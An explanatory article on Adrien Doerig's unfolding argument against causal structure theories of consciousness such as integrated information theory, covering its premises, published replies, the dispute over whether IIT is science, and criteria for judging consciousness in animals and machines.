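# Adrien Doerig's unfolding argument and the question of consciousness beyond humans

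## Doerig and the unfolding argument

Adrien Doerig is a cognitive neuroscientist who studies human vision, builds neural-network models of the brain, and works on how scientists should test theories of consciousness. He trained in psychophysics, the measurement of perception through controlled stimuli and responses, in Michael Herzog's laboratory at the École polytechnique fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL). He defended his thesis, *Crowding and the Architecture of the Visual System*, on 7 February 2020. It is mainly about crowding, the way clutter around an object makes the object harder to recognise. He later worked in computational neuroscience in Osnabrück, then moved to Freie Universität Berlin. The university's page lists him as a guest professor ("Gastprofessor"), while a 2026 Foresight Institute biography describes him as professor of cognitive computational neuroscience there.

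*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig et al., 2019) sets out to show that a family of theories of consciousness is either false or outside science. Doerig wrote it during his doctoral years with the neuroscientist Aaron Schurger, Kathryn Hess of EPFL's Laboratory for Topology and Neuroscience, and Herzog.

Consciousness here means subjective experience. A state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Nobody can observe another person's experience directly, so experimenters rely on reports, meaning any behaviour, such as speaking or pressing a button, by which subjects indicate what they experience. In one visual masking experiment, an arrow appears for 14 milliseconds and a second arrow follows it. People report seeing the first arrow when the gap between the two is long but not when it is short, although even then the first arrow speeds up their response to the second if both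 point the same way. In binocular rivalry, one eye gets a picture of a cat and the other a picture of a house, and people report seeing first one picture and then the other after a few seconds. A theory of consciousness has to explain changes like these.

### Loops, and the theories that depend on them

A neural network, biological or artificial, consists of units that each combine several incoming signals into one outgoing signal. In a feedforward network, signals run only from input to output. A recurrent network has loops, so a unit's activity can later affect that same unit. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) point out in *Going in circles is the way forward* that neurons in the primate visual cortex form loops within small local circuits, and that most of the long-range connections between visual areas run in both directions.

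Two theories give these loops a central place. One is integrated information theory (IIT), founded by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. Its proponents start from features that they take every experience to have, such as unity, and infer what a physical system must be like to have experiences with those features. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) presents the current version. The theory's measure of integrated information, φ (phi), gauges how far a system's causal influence on itself exceeds that of its parts taken separately. It is calculated by cutting the system where a cut does the least damage and measuring what is lost. In a feedforward network, cutting the influence of later units on earlier ones destroys nothing, because there is no such influence. So φ is zero, and according to IIT the network is not conscious, whatever it can do.

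The other is recurrent processing theory (RPT), due to Victor Lamme. On this theory, a percept becomes conscious when feedback joins the first forward sweep of activity through the visual system. Lamme (2020), in *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing*, reviews the evidence, much of it from recordings in the primary visual cortex of monkeys. The animals view a square of line segments that stands out from its background only because its lines have a different orientation. At first the neurons respond equally to lines in the square and in the background, but from about 100 milliseconds they respond more strongly to the square. Anaesthesia abolishes this difference but leaves the early response intact. The difference is also missing when the animal does not see the square.

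Doerig and his co-authors call IIT and RPT causal structure theories because both hold that a system is conscious when its parts affect one another in a particular pattern. What the system is made of does not matter, so both theories allow for consciousness in non-biological systems that have the right abstract network structure, as *When philosophical nuance matters* notes.

Functionalist theories tie consciousness to the functions a system performs, however it implements them. In global workspace theory (GWT), for example, a content is conscious when the system broadcasts it to many processes at once, so that memory, speech and planning can all use it. Most descriptions of the workspace also involve loops, so the difference between functionalist and causal structure theories is easy to miss. Functionalists see the loops as one way to achieve the broadcast, while causal structure theorists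 see them as what consciousness consists of.

### Four premises and a dilemma

The argument turns on the input-output function of a system, the rule that says which outputs it gives for which inputs, whatever happens inside. Doerig and colleagues state four premises, which in slightly simplified form run:

1. Science relies on physical measurements, and in the study of consciousness these rest on subjective reports.
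2. Every recurrent system has feedforward counterparts with the same input-output function, and every feedforward system has recurrent ones.
3. If two systems have identical input-output functions, no experiment can tell them apart by physical measurement, unless it measures brain activity or other inner workings.
4. Brain activity cannot serve in advance as a sign of consciousness, because its relation to consciousness is the thing under investigation.

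The argument leaves defenders of a causal structure theory with two options. If they accept that the feedforward counterpart of a conscious recurrent system can be conscious, their theory is false. If they insist that the counterpart is unconscious, although it passes every test the original passes, no evidence can bear on their claim, and the theory lies outside science.

The premise about reports determines what counts as data. An experimenter can tell that the masked arrow was invisible only from the subject's failure to report it, or from another measure that earlier work has tied to reports. The premise about counterparts is mathematical. It supplies the pairs of systems that the rest of the argument relies on, one with loops and one without. Doerig and colleagues call replacing the first with the second "unfolding".

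The third premise follows from treating an experiment as an input-output function, with stimuli as the inputs and button presses and words as the outputs. A researcher who stimulates the brain through implanted electrodes, or with magnetic pulses through the skull, is also supplying input, though not through the eyes and ears. If the function is taken to include these inputs, two systems with the same function will respond alike to such interventions.

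The fourth premise answers an obvious objection, that one could look inside the two systems, see that only one has loops, and declare that one conscious. A brain measure counts as a sign of consciousness because it matches what subjects report. Researchers take the late activity in the visual cortex seriously because it appears when subjects see the figure and disappears when they do not, and they learn from behaviour whether subjects saw it. An unfolded system gives the same reports with no loops, so the evidence linking consciousness to loops in one system equally links it to their absence in the other. Dismissing the second system's reports because it lacks loops presupposes that consciousness requires loops. Doerig and colleagues call this circular, and much of the later dispute over the premises concerns this step.

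The same reasoning rules out any test between rival causal structure theories. IIT and RPT differ on which structure matters, and different mathematical versions of φ assign different values to the same systems. No report could favour one over another, because systems with each kind of structure can produce the same report.

### A looped unit and its loop-free equivalent

A single unit whose output feeds back into itself is a simple example of how unfolding works. The unit holds one binary value, s, which starts at 0. At each step it receives a binary input, x, and s becomes 1 if exactly one of x and the previous s is 1, and 0 otherwise. In symbols, sₜ = sₜ₋₁ ⊕ xₜ, where ⊕ means "exclusive or". The unit therefore tracks the parity of its inputs. After three inputs, s is 1 if an odd number of them were 1, and 0 if an even number were.

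Three units, A, B and C, can replace the loop if each performs one of the three steps, using the same rule. A combines a constant 0 with the first input, B combines A's output with the second input, and C combines B's output with the third. Signals run only from A to B to C, so no unit receives anything that depends on its own earlier output. There are only eight possible strings of three binary inputs, so checking them all is easy.

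| Input string | Looped unit after steps 1, 2, 3 | Outputs of A, B, C | Final output of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 000 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |

Someone who sees only the inputs and final outputs cannot tell which device is in the box, but IIT treats the two differently. The chain is feedforward, so its φ is zero. The looped unit influences its own next state, and Albantakis and colleagues allow even a single unit (a "monad") to count as a minimal conscious entity, so the looped unit may qualify under the current version of the theory.

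The equivalence is exact, but only for a duration fixed in advance. The chain has no place for a fourth input, whereas the looped unit can keep taking inputs indefinitely. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) points out that a recurrent network running for infinite time would need an infinitely deep feedforward equivalent. The size of the unrolled network also grows with duration. Engineers unroll recurrent networks to check their safety, and *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) reports that unrolling a network with n memory units for t steps requires (t − 1) × n new units. That is two for the parity device and nearly ten million for a network with a thousand memory units running for ten thousand steps. Every experiment ends, however, so a finite feedforward network is enough for any given experiment.

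Both sides agree that a recurrent network and a feedforward one can behave identically, and proponents of IIT published a richer example five years before the unfolding argument. In *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) compared a small recurrent system with a feedforward network that behaves identically over at least four time steps (6,561 possible input sequences). They built the feedforward network by passing each element's state down a chain, one link per time step, so that later units could still use past states. The recurrent system had integrated information of 0.76 in the state they depict. The feedforward network needed many more elements and connections, and its integrated information was zero.

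For brains, Doerig and colleagues rely on more general theorems. One, by Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, concerns feedforward networks with a layer of units between input and output. Kriegeskorte and Golan (2019), in *Neural network models and deep learning*, explain that each unit in the middle layer contributes a ramp, a few overlapping ramps pick out a small patch of the space of inputs, and enough patches let the network give nearly the right output everywhere. Schäfer and Zimmermann proved a companion result for recurrent networks. Under both theorems, some finite network can approximate the desired output to within any margin of error one chooses. That is weaker than the word "identical" in the premises suggests, although the error can be made smaller than any instrument could detect.

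Systems with finitely many states allow an exact result with no time limit. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, use the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, by which every finite-state machine has an equivalent "cascade" of simpler machines with signals running only one way between them. They find that any such cascade has zero integrated information under the 2014 version of IIT. But each machine in the cascade still has its own state, so this is a looser sense of "feedforward" than the one in the parity example. The looped parity unit could itself be one of the machines in a cascade.

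### Raising φ without changing the function

Unfolding shows that a system with zero φ can behave as conscious people do. Conversely, the appendix to the 2019 paper describes how to implement any function in a system with as much φ as one likes.

Start with a feedforward network that computes some function F. Pick a layer in the middle and split the computation there: the layers up to that point compute f₁ and the rest compute f₂, so that F(x) = f₂(f₁(x)). Now insert a recurrent device with high φ after the middle layer. Whatever else it does, the device turns its input into an output, and so applies some function g. Directly after it, insert a feedforward network that computes the inverse, g⁻¹, and undoes what the device did. The whole now computes

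f₂(g⁻¹(g(f₁(x)))) = f₂(f₁(x)) = F(x),

which is the function it computed before. For this to work, g must never turn two different inputs into the same output, or no inverse could recover which one came in.

The φ of the enlarged network equals the φ of the inserted device, because the feedforward parts add nothing. Devices with arbitrarily high φ are also easy to find. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described some in 2014, and Tononi agreed that IIT assigns them high φ. They include large grids of exclusive-or gates and circuits that repeatedly apply a Vandermonde matrix. Such circuits do nothing that anyone would associate with a mind. Yet according to IIT, inserting a large enough one into a network that reproduces a sleeping person's behaviour would make the network more conscious than someone wide awake.

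Doerig and colleagues call the combined result a double dissociation. A system can behave as if awake with a φ of zero, or as if asleep with an enormous φ, so high φ is neither necessary nor sufficient for the data that researchers collect in experiments on consciousness. They also apply the method to what a system experiences. In IIT, the content of consciousness depends on the part of the system with the most integrated information. Suppose a feedforward network reproduces the reports of a person in a binocular rivalry experiment. Suppose a researcher then adds a recurrent network whose structure, by IIT's rules, amounts to the smell of ham, and cancels its effect on the output in the same way. The system would still report seeing a cat, while IIT implies that it is smelling ham.

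φ can still be useful in the clinic. A practical stand-in for φ is low in coma, intermediate in minimally conscious patients and highest in wakefulness, and Doerig and colleagues accept that it may be a good marker of consciousness in humans. They think the correlation is a by-product of how human brains process information, and reject only the further claim that φ is identical to consciousness.

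### The hearing implant

To bring the dilemma closer to a human case, Doerig and colleagues imagine a surgeon who replaces the recurrent tissue that processes sound in a patient's brain with a feedforward implant. The implant responds to any train of nerve impulses with the same output train as the tissue would have, so the rest of the brain works exactly as before. After the operation, the patient still says that the drizzle of the rain is music to her ears. She follows conversations and gives the same answers as before in any experiment about which sounds she consciously hears.

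A causal structure theorist now has to say whether the patient hears anything. If she does, auditory experience did not need the loops, and the theory is wrong. If her hearing has changed or gone, nothing she says or does shows it, and nobody, including her, could ever report the loss. Doerig and his colleagues grant that the brain's hearing system may be too entangled with the rest to be replaced separately, but reply that one can unfold the whole brain instead. The resulting "feedforward brain" would describe seeing red, take part in rivalry experiments, and fall asleep and wake up just as its owner did. Building it would be hopelessly impractical, but simpler pairs already exist, since researchers have trained both feedforward and recurrent networks to play Atari video games at a superhuman level.

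An unfolded network resembles the philosophical zombie, which behaves exactly like a conscious person but feels nothing. However, if zombies are possible, they count against every physicalist account of consciousness, including functionalist ones, whereas unfolding threatens only causal structure theories. One can also answer the zombie argument by denying that zombies are possible, but the existence of unfolded networks is a mathematical result.

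### Why functionalist theories escape

Unfolding changes a system's wiring but not its function. Under a theory that ties consciousness to function, unfolding therefore doesn't change whether the system is conscious, and the dilemma does not arise. Doerig and colleagues exempt global workspace theory (GWT) for this reason, along with predictive processing theories and higher-order theories, on which a state is conscious when the brain represents itself as being in it.

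The exemption needs defence in the case of GWT, because its proponents usually describe the workspace as a highly recurrent network in the frontal and parietal lobes, where loops keep a content active long enough for other processes to use it. Doerig and colleagues answer with a toy model that has no loops. Two feedforward networks, say one for sight and one for sound, process incoming signals and send their results to a workspace. The workspace is a third feedforward network in which each layer copies its contents to the next. Since each layer corresponds to a moment in time, the copying preserves the information over time, much as the chain of units carried the running parity forward. Other networks can read and use the contents at any layer. The model creates contents and makes them widely available, which are the two functions that matter in GWT, and one could fold it back into a recurrent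 network without losing either.

GWT would lose this exemption if a proponent held that recurrence itself is essential and broadcasting alone is not enough, because GWT would then be a causal structure theory.

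## Replies to the unfolding argument and the authors' answers

### Brain measurements as evidence

Johannes Kleiner, of the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy, replied in 2020 with a mathematical analysis of the four premises. He proved that they create the same difficulty for almost all theories of consciousness, a much stronger result than Doerig and colleagues had drawn from them. He also rejected the premise that brain activity cannot serve in advance as a sign of consciousness. He found that the argument fails if researchers may test theories against measurements of brain activity.

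Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) answered their critics in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*. In their view, science has access to experience only through reports, brain activity and the relationship between the two. They maintain that no experiment on such third-person data, even one that includes brain measurements, can test IIT as a theory of consciousness.

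A scan of the patient with the hearing implant would show that the implant has no loops. A supporter of recurrent processing theory would conclude that she hears nothing, and a supporter of global workspace theory that she hears as before, though both would accept the scan. Measurements of an intact brain can be more informative. If people reliably reported seeing a figure while recordings showed no feedback to the visual cortex, that would count against recurrent processing theory, and no unfolded brain would be needed. Kleiner's objection therefore works against the blanket claim that causal structure theories lie outside science, but it doesn't explain how anyone could test what those theories imply about a system that has no loops and reports exactly what people report.

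### Starting from experience

Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun defended IIT in a 2019 reply, objecting to the functionalist and behaviourist outlook they saw in the unfolding argument. On their approach, a theory can also draw support from a match between the structure of experience, which each of us knows in the first person, and the structure of a physical system.

*Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* illustrates IIT's starting point with an empty, dark screen that fills the field of vision. Even the experience of seeing this screen belongs to a particular subject and has parts, which are "spots" of any size that can connect, fuse and include one another.

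IIT offers a physical counterpart for these spots. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, describe a flat grid of units with connections between neighbours. Dividing an unbroken patch of the grid in two always cuts a connection, whereas a scattered set of units is already in separate pieces. By IIT's rules, only the unbroken patches contribute to the experience as wholes, and they overlap in the same pattern as the spots. Barrett and colleagues criticise much of the theory's mathematics but consider this an achievement no other major theory has matched. According to IIT, a feedforward replacement for the grid has no experience, whatever it reports. IIT's supporters thus have a reason to treat the two systems differently that does not come from comparing their reports.

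Herzog and colleagues reply that pure first-person experience cannot be a scientific foundation because nobody can measure it, and that treating it as ground truth means asserting what data should establish. They add that IIT undermines itself. Its axioms, the properties it takes every experience to have, depend on what people report about their own experience. Yet according to IIT, an unfolded copy of an IIT theorist would write the same axioms while experiencing nothing. They conclude that IIT makes experience epiphenomenal, meaning it has no effect on anything, including what people say about it. In that case, nobody can trust the reports behind the axioms, and anyone who accepts IIT has to give up the axioms.

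The point about measurement is stronger than the charge of self-refutation. Reports might fail to match experience in engineered systems but still match it in people. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch had already inferred from the existence of feedforward equivalents that no ultimate Turing test for consciousness can exist. They still thought that behaviour gives a good first guess about people and other evolved organisms. An IIT theorist can therefore trust human reports and distrust those of unfolded networks. But that trust depends on a claim about evolved organisms, while the first-person defence was supposed to rely on experience alone. Some of the axioms also don't come straight from introspection. One holds that an experience has definite limits, with no larger or smaller experience existing alongside it. Barrett and colleagues call this a reasonable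 assumption that introspection does not make obvious.

### The charge of behaviourism

In *When philosophical nuance matters*, Marius Usher, Niccolò Negro, Hilla Jacobson and Tsuchiya argue that the unfolding argument's premises prove too much. Their main example is Blockhead, a robot imagined by the philosopher Ned Block. Blockhead acts like a person by looking up each response in an enormous table of things people would be likely to do or say. Most functionalists deny that it has a mind like ours, because they judge minds by the processing that leads from stimulus to response.

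The unfolding argument can also be applied to Blockhead, which has the same input-output function as a person. No experiment that relies on reports can distinguish the two, and the argument's premises don't allow anyone to determine which is conscious by looking inside them. A functionalist who says that only the person is conscious therefore faces the same dilemma as a supporter of IIT. The way to avoid it is to hold that behaviour alone determines whether something is conscious, which is behaviourism.

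Herzog and colleagues say their position is functionalist, not behaviourist. They also offer a version of the argument in which a computer simulation of a person's brain controls a robot. The computer performs its steps one at a time, so its causal structure differs from the brain's, yet the robot passes every test the person passes. Usher and colleagues note that this closely resembles another of Block's thought experiments, in which the population of China replaces the neurons of a brain and communicates by telephone. Block used it to argue against functionalism.

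The simulation supports Herzog and colleagues' case better than Blockhead supports their critics' case, since it reproduces the brain's processing as well as its outputs. A functionalist can call both the person and the robot conscious because their processing is the same, without becoming a behaviourist. IIT's supporters deny that the same processing is enough. Blockhead remains a problem for the premises as Doerig and colleagues wrote them, because those premises mention only input-output functions.

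Usher and colleagues think evidence about consciousness need not be limited to input-output behaviour. They think neural evidence can help decide between theories, and that the first-person perspective supplies evidence without which the field could not have begun. However, they would narrow the range of systems on which researchers test theories. In their view, a theory should first explain human consciousness, using behavioural, neural and phenomenological evidence together, before anyone judges it by what it implies about systems very unlike us.

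Albantakis (2025) makes a similar argument for IIT in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*. She argues that theories can be validated only through our own experience, in healthy adults who can report it. She lists predictions researchers can test in such people. One is that silent neurons may contribute to experience if they are still functionally connected. Another is that changing the connections within the relevant part of the brain should change experience even if activity stays the same.

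Such results could count for or against IIT as an account of human brains. Extending the theory to an unfolded network is harder because the loops and the functions occur together in humans, so evidence that favours one will usually favour the other. Supporters would have to appeal to something else, such as the fit between the grid and visual space.

In *Silver bullets and sensory horizons*, Herzog and Doerig also criticise a theory by Fleming and Michel that associates consciousness with functions such as reality monitoring. They object that a system could perform these functions without consciousness, and that the theory may make consciousness epiphenomenal. This is close to their earlier objection to IIT, which makes their 2019 exemption of functionalist theories from the unfolding argument look less secure.

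### Learning and continuous time

Another reply concerns the equivalence between recurrent and feedforward networks. Brains are plastic, meaning that their connections change as they learn. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, cites a result by O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues, including Schurger, that a static feedforward network cannot act as a universal substitute for a plastic recurrent one. The strength of this objection depends on what counts as the input. A fixed network that receives only the present stimulus cannot respond differently after learning, but one that receives the whole history of stimuli, as the chain of parity units did, could in principle reproduce the effects of learning over a fixed period, though it would have to be enormously larger.

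*Time consciousness* traces the controversy to how time is treated. Unfolding adds layers in space, but the system still receives an input at one discrete moment and gives an output at a later one. Two networks can have the same input and output at those moments but differ in what happens between them. The paper also notes that Doerig and his colleagues favour discrete over continuous theories of perception. If experience is continuous, a match at discrete moments might leave out something essential. But experiments record reports with limited precision, so a critic would still have to explain how the difference could appear in the data.

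### The substitution argument

Kleiner developed his claim about "almost all theories" with the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, a former student of Tononi. Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, begin with a formal description of how researchers test a theory. An experiment on a physical system p produces a dataset o. One part of the dataset, oᵢ, concerns the system's inner workings, as brain scans do. Another part, oᵣ, consists of reports. The theory uses oᵢ to predict which experiences the system could be having; call this set pred(o). The experimenter uses oᵣ to infer which experience it is having; call this inf(o). The data falsify the theory if the inferred experience is not among the predicted ones:

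inf(o) ∉ pred(o).

A substitution replaces p with a system p′ that gives the same reports, although the theory makes an incompatible prediction about it. If o′ is the dataset from p′, then

inf(o) = inf(o′), while pred(o) ∩ pred(o′) = ∅.

One experience cannot belong to two sets that have no members in common, so prediction and inference must disagree for at least one of the systems. Unfolding is a special case of this. Suppose IIT correctly predicts that a person is seeing a cat. It predicts that the person's unfolded counterpart experiences nothing, but the counterpart also reports a cat, so the prediction conflicts with the experience inferred from that report.

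Kleiner and Hoel call internal data and reports independent if the internal data can vary while the reports stay the same. They prove that independence guarantees a substitution for every possible report, provided the theory does not make overlapping predictions about everything. From this they derive their first theorem, that either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is falsified before anyone runs an experiment.

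The proof shows that, for each possible report, prediction and inference disagree about at least one system. This is weaker than the claim that "every inference is wrong". If the theory is right about that system, the report is misleading there, but the same report may be accurate when a person gives it. So the theorem refutes a theory only for someone who trusts the substitutes' reports, which supporters of IIT refuse to do.

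Their second theorem covers the opposite case, strict dependence, in which the reports fix the internal data that the theory uses. For some function f,

oᵢ = f(oᵣ).

If a theory equates what people are conscious of with what they can report, then someone who can report a cat is conscious of a cat by definition, and no conceivable dataset could contain a mismatch between the theory's predictions and people's reports. In general, a strictly dependent theory is either already falsified or unfalsifiable. The pairs of internal data and reports that could conceivably occur are the same as those that do occur, so an experiment can't provide new evidence about the theory.

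Behaviourist theories have this form, and Kleiner and Hoel think that global workspace theory arguably does too, though that depends on the version. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025) compared IIT with a version of the workspace theory that predicts a widespread burst of brain activity, or "ignition". The researchers generally found no ignition when a stimulus disappeared, although the theory predicted it. Since this prediction could fail, reports alone did not determine it.

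This argument applies much more widely than the one from 2019, which threatens only theories for which the loops matter. Kleiner and Hoel allow any replacement that preserves the reports, including a general-purpose computer with a quite different design. The loop-free workspace that Doerig and colleagues devised would not protect global workspace theory here, because a machine could give the same reports without broadcasting anything. Hoel later made the point with programs, using the fact that every computable input-output function has a shortest program that computes it. If a theory's prediction changes when this program replaces the original one, there is a mismatch. If the prediction never changes, it depends only on the input-output function, and the theory is trivial.

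Kleiner and Hoel also blame the way researchers test theories of consciousness in general, rather than one class of theories as Doerig and colleagues do. A physicist can predict temperature from the motion of molecules and check the prediction with a thermometer. In consciousness research, both the prediction and the check come from the physical state of the same system. Kleiner and Hoel suggest "lenient dependency" as a remedy, in which predictions and inferences constrain each other without either determining the other. In 2021, they knew of no theory that achieved this. Hoel now argues that theories based on continual learning do.

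Kleiner and Hoel reject testing theories only on humans, although this would block most substitutions. They say it would mean that an octopus's behaviour carries no information about its experience, and that researchers could use a theory to deny that an animal is in pain even when it acts as if it is. This overstates the problem, since researchers can give human reports more weight and still give animal behaviour some. Their other objection, which could be stronger, is that substitutions probably exist within human brains, especially if experimenters intervene with magnetic pulses. An actual example would show the mismatch in subjects whose reports everyone trusts.

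Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, reach a related dilemma with an electronic tollbooth that lifts its barrier after eight quarters. They design two circuits for it, each with three bits and eight internal states. The circuits use different binary labels for the states. When they assign the labels at random, the bits influence one another in both directions and φ is above zero. With carefully chosen labels, influence between the bits runs only one way and φ is zero. Influence also runs one way in ordinary binary counting, where the last digit flips with every coin, the middle digit flips if the last is 1, and the first flips if both of the others are 1. Since both circuits have three bits, network size cannot explain the difference in φ, as it could with an unfolded brain.

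If observers infer consciousness from what the tollbooth does, they must draw the same conclusion about both circuits, and IIT is already falsified. If they infer it from the binary labels, they use the same information that determines φ, and nothing could falsify the theory. Hanson and Walker conclude that a theory's predictions must be the same for all systems that observers cannot tell apart by the chosen method of inference.

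### The dispute over whether IIT is science

In an open letter in September 2023, more than 100 academics called IIT pseudoscience. The group, which calls itself IIT-Concerned, restated its case in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, published in *Nature Neuroscience* with Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues (2025) as the named authors. The group's members listed there include Hanson and three of the 2019 paper's four authors, Doerig, Herzog and Schurger.

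The group's central complaint does not depend on the unfolding argument. According to The New York Times (2025), the group objected that the experiment comparing IIT with global workspace theory failed to test IIT's fundamental claims. Someone could agree and still think a better experiment would test them. The unfolding argument goes further, because it implies that no experiment on reports and brains could test them. The two objections are still closely related. Hoel wrote in *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, that he had explored the letter's main issue in greater technical detail than anyone else.

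Hoel still defended IIT. In Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*, he said that other theories of consciousness are open to the same criticism about a lack of meaningful tests. Liad Mudrik, who co-led the experiment, told the magazine that her team had falsified one of IIT's predictions. In the published results, the researchers did not find the sustained synchronisation within the back of the cortex that IIT predicted. That is hard to reconcile with the charge that IIT has no testable content. But the prediction concerns where and how activity occurs in human brains, and a supporter could give it up while keeping the claim that consciousness is integrated information.

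IIT's proponents answered the charge of pseudoscience in the same journal. In *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2025), including Hoel and Tsuchiya, say that IIT starts from subjective experience and accounts for it in objective, testable terms. They see the charge as a symptom of a crisis in the dominant view, which treats consciousness as a matter of computation and function. They wrote that the earlier letter "had much fervor and little fact". In a separate commentary, Alex Gomez-Marin and Anil Seth critically examined the charge and looked for constructive lessons in the dispute.

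Seth is also a co-author of the 2026 paper by Barrett and colleagues, which separates a "strong" IIT from a "weak" one. Strong IIT identifies every experience, in any system, with the quantities the theory defines. But Barrett and colleagues find that φ is not well defined for real physical systems, and nobody has computed it for one. Researchers have only used proxies, the best known of which measures how varied the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse is. The response stays local and uniform in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, but spreads and becomes more varied in waking people. These results fit IIT, but they fit weaker versions of it equally well, and arguably global workspace theory too.

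Weak IIT is only a search for measures that help explain consciousness in particular experimental settings. It includes no claim about unfolded networks, so the unfolding argument does not apply to it.

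## Judging whether animals and machines are conscious

A theory can withstand the unfolding argument and still be no help in judging whether an octopus or a computer is conscious. In *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) made unfolding one of four criteria and applied all four to 13 theories. They suspected that consciousness research has so many incompatible theories because it lacks strict rules about how data should constrain them.

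### Four criteria for theories

The first criterion is that a theory should explain cases with both a conscious and an unconscious version. In a masking experiment, researchers can choose a delay at which people see the target on only half the trials, even though the display is the same every time. The theory has to explain this difference. The rubber hand illusion, in which people come to feel that a fake hand is their own, does not meet this standard. Their experience changes, but they are conscious of owning a hand throughout. A theory must also cover many such cases. Six model neurons can reproduce binocular rivalry, but Doerig and colleagues do not count that as a model of consciousness.

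The second criterion is unfolding. Anyone who thinks loops or other causal structures are essential to consciousness has to explain how an experiment could support or refute that claim.

The third concerns small networks. In 2007, Herzog and two colleagues argued that many theories imply consciousness in networks of fewer than ten neurons. A theorist who denies that these networks are conscious has to say what they lack. Pointing to their size is not enough, because a million neurons that all do the same thing behave like one. A theorist who accepts that they are conscious needs a cut-off but cannot set it from data, because nobody has a conscious and an unconscious version of a ten-neuron network to compare. If ten neurons are enough, a human brain may contain billions of conscious subsystems, although a person seems to have a single consciousness.

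Under the fourth criterion, a theory should specify which systems other than awake humans are conscious. Doerig and colleagues reproduce a brain scan of a person who lives a normal life despite greatly reduced brain volume. Theories based on standard anatomy are hard to apply to such a brain. They compare the problem to explaining Microsoft Word, which runs on several operating systems, so describing the code and hardware of the Windows version does not explain what makes something Word.

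### Precise theories and vague ones

IIT makes quantitative predictions about any system, and Doerig and colleagues think it may meet the fourth criterion better than any rival. It also addresses masking and sleep. But it is vulnerable to the unfolding argument, and its supporters accept that two neurons connected in a loop are conscious. IIT sets the cut-off for consciousness at any φ above zero. Doerig and colleagues consider this partly arbitrary, because other measures satisfy the theory's axioms and give very different results.

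According to GWT, masking works by keeping the target out of the workspace. The theory escapes the unfolding argument and applies to any creature with the right architecture. But two input neurons connected to a tiny workspace have that architecture, and arguably so does the immune system. Supporters of GWT do not usually regard either as conscious, so they need a further condition, which might matter more than broadcasting does.

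Rodolfo Llinás and colleagues proposed a biological theory in which consciousness depends on loops between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Rhythmic activity in these loops synchronises neurons that represent different features. The rhythm is strong during waking and weak during dreamless sleep, and damage to the part of the thalamus that generates it leads to coma. The theory therefore meets the first criterion, and it does not imply that ten neurons in a dish are conscious. But it does not help us judge whether animals without a thalamus are conscious. A supporter could say that some of these animals have an equivalent, but would then have to explain what makes it equivalent. If the answer is a computation, such as synchronising signals from several sources, a handful of neurons could probably perform it.

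Doerig and colleagues see this trade-off across the field. Higher-order theories are an example. If any second stage of processing counts as a system representing its own state, every two-stage computer program is conscious. If only something like human thought counts, proponents have to explain which other creatures have it.

The small-network criterion has less evidence than the first. No experiment has shown that two neurons connected in a loop are unconscious, so IIT's supporters don't contradict any data when they say such a pair is conscious. Doerig and colleagues present the criteria as challenges for theorists and do not recommend discarding every theory that fails one.

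### An agent that learned to track its own attention

Michael Graziano's attention schema theory illustrates the trade-off. According to the theory, the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention, and this model leads people to attribute consciousness to themselves. The 2020 review found the theory too vague about which other systems model attention in the right way. In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) investigated whether an artificial agent would learn to model its attention without a built-in model.

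The agent played a simple video game in which it had to catch a ball, one black pixel falling down a grid, with a paddle. At each step, every pixel had a 50% chance of turning black, which hid the ball. The agent could see clearly only inside a small "attention window", which it had to keep moving to follow the ball. It also controlled a black square on a separate grid. The square started in the same position as the window, but the agent could move it independently and use it in any way.

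The agent gained 0.5 points for each step with the ball inside the window and lost 0.5 otherwise. It gained 2 points for catching the ball and lost 2 for missing it. Piefke and colleagues measured average scores over 2,000 new trials:

| Agent | Tracking score (maximum 4) | Catching score (maximum 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with the movable square | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Same agent, square moving at random | 0.93 | −0.03 |
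| Same agent, square removed | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Trained without the square | −0.39 | −0.84 |
| Trained with a built-in copy of the window | 3.73 | 1.77 |

Moving the square at random gives a fairer comparison than removing it, because the agent had never learned to play without a square. The agent's performance collapsed in both cases. The agent with the movable square did about as well as one whose square always copied the window exactly.

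To find out what the square encoded, the researchers trained another network to identify which of 64 positions the window occupied. It was right 61% of the time using the square alone, 60% using the agent's view of the game, and 81% using both, compared with 1.6% for guessing. But a randomly moving square still allowed 40% accuracy, partly because the square and the window both moved down one row at each step. The learned movements therefore account for only part of the 61%. They gave the agent hints about its attention without copying the window's position.

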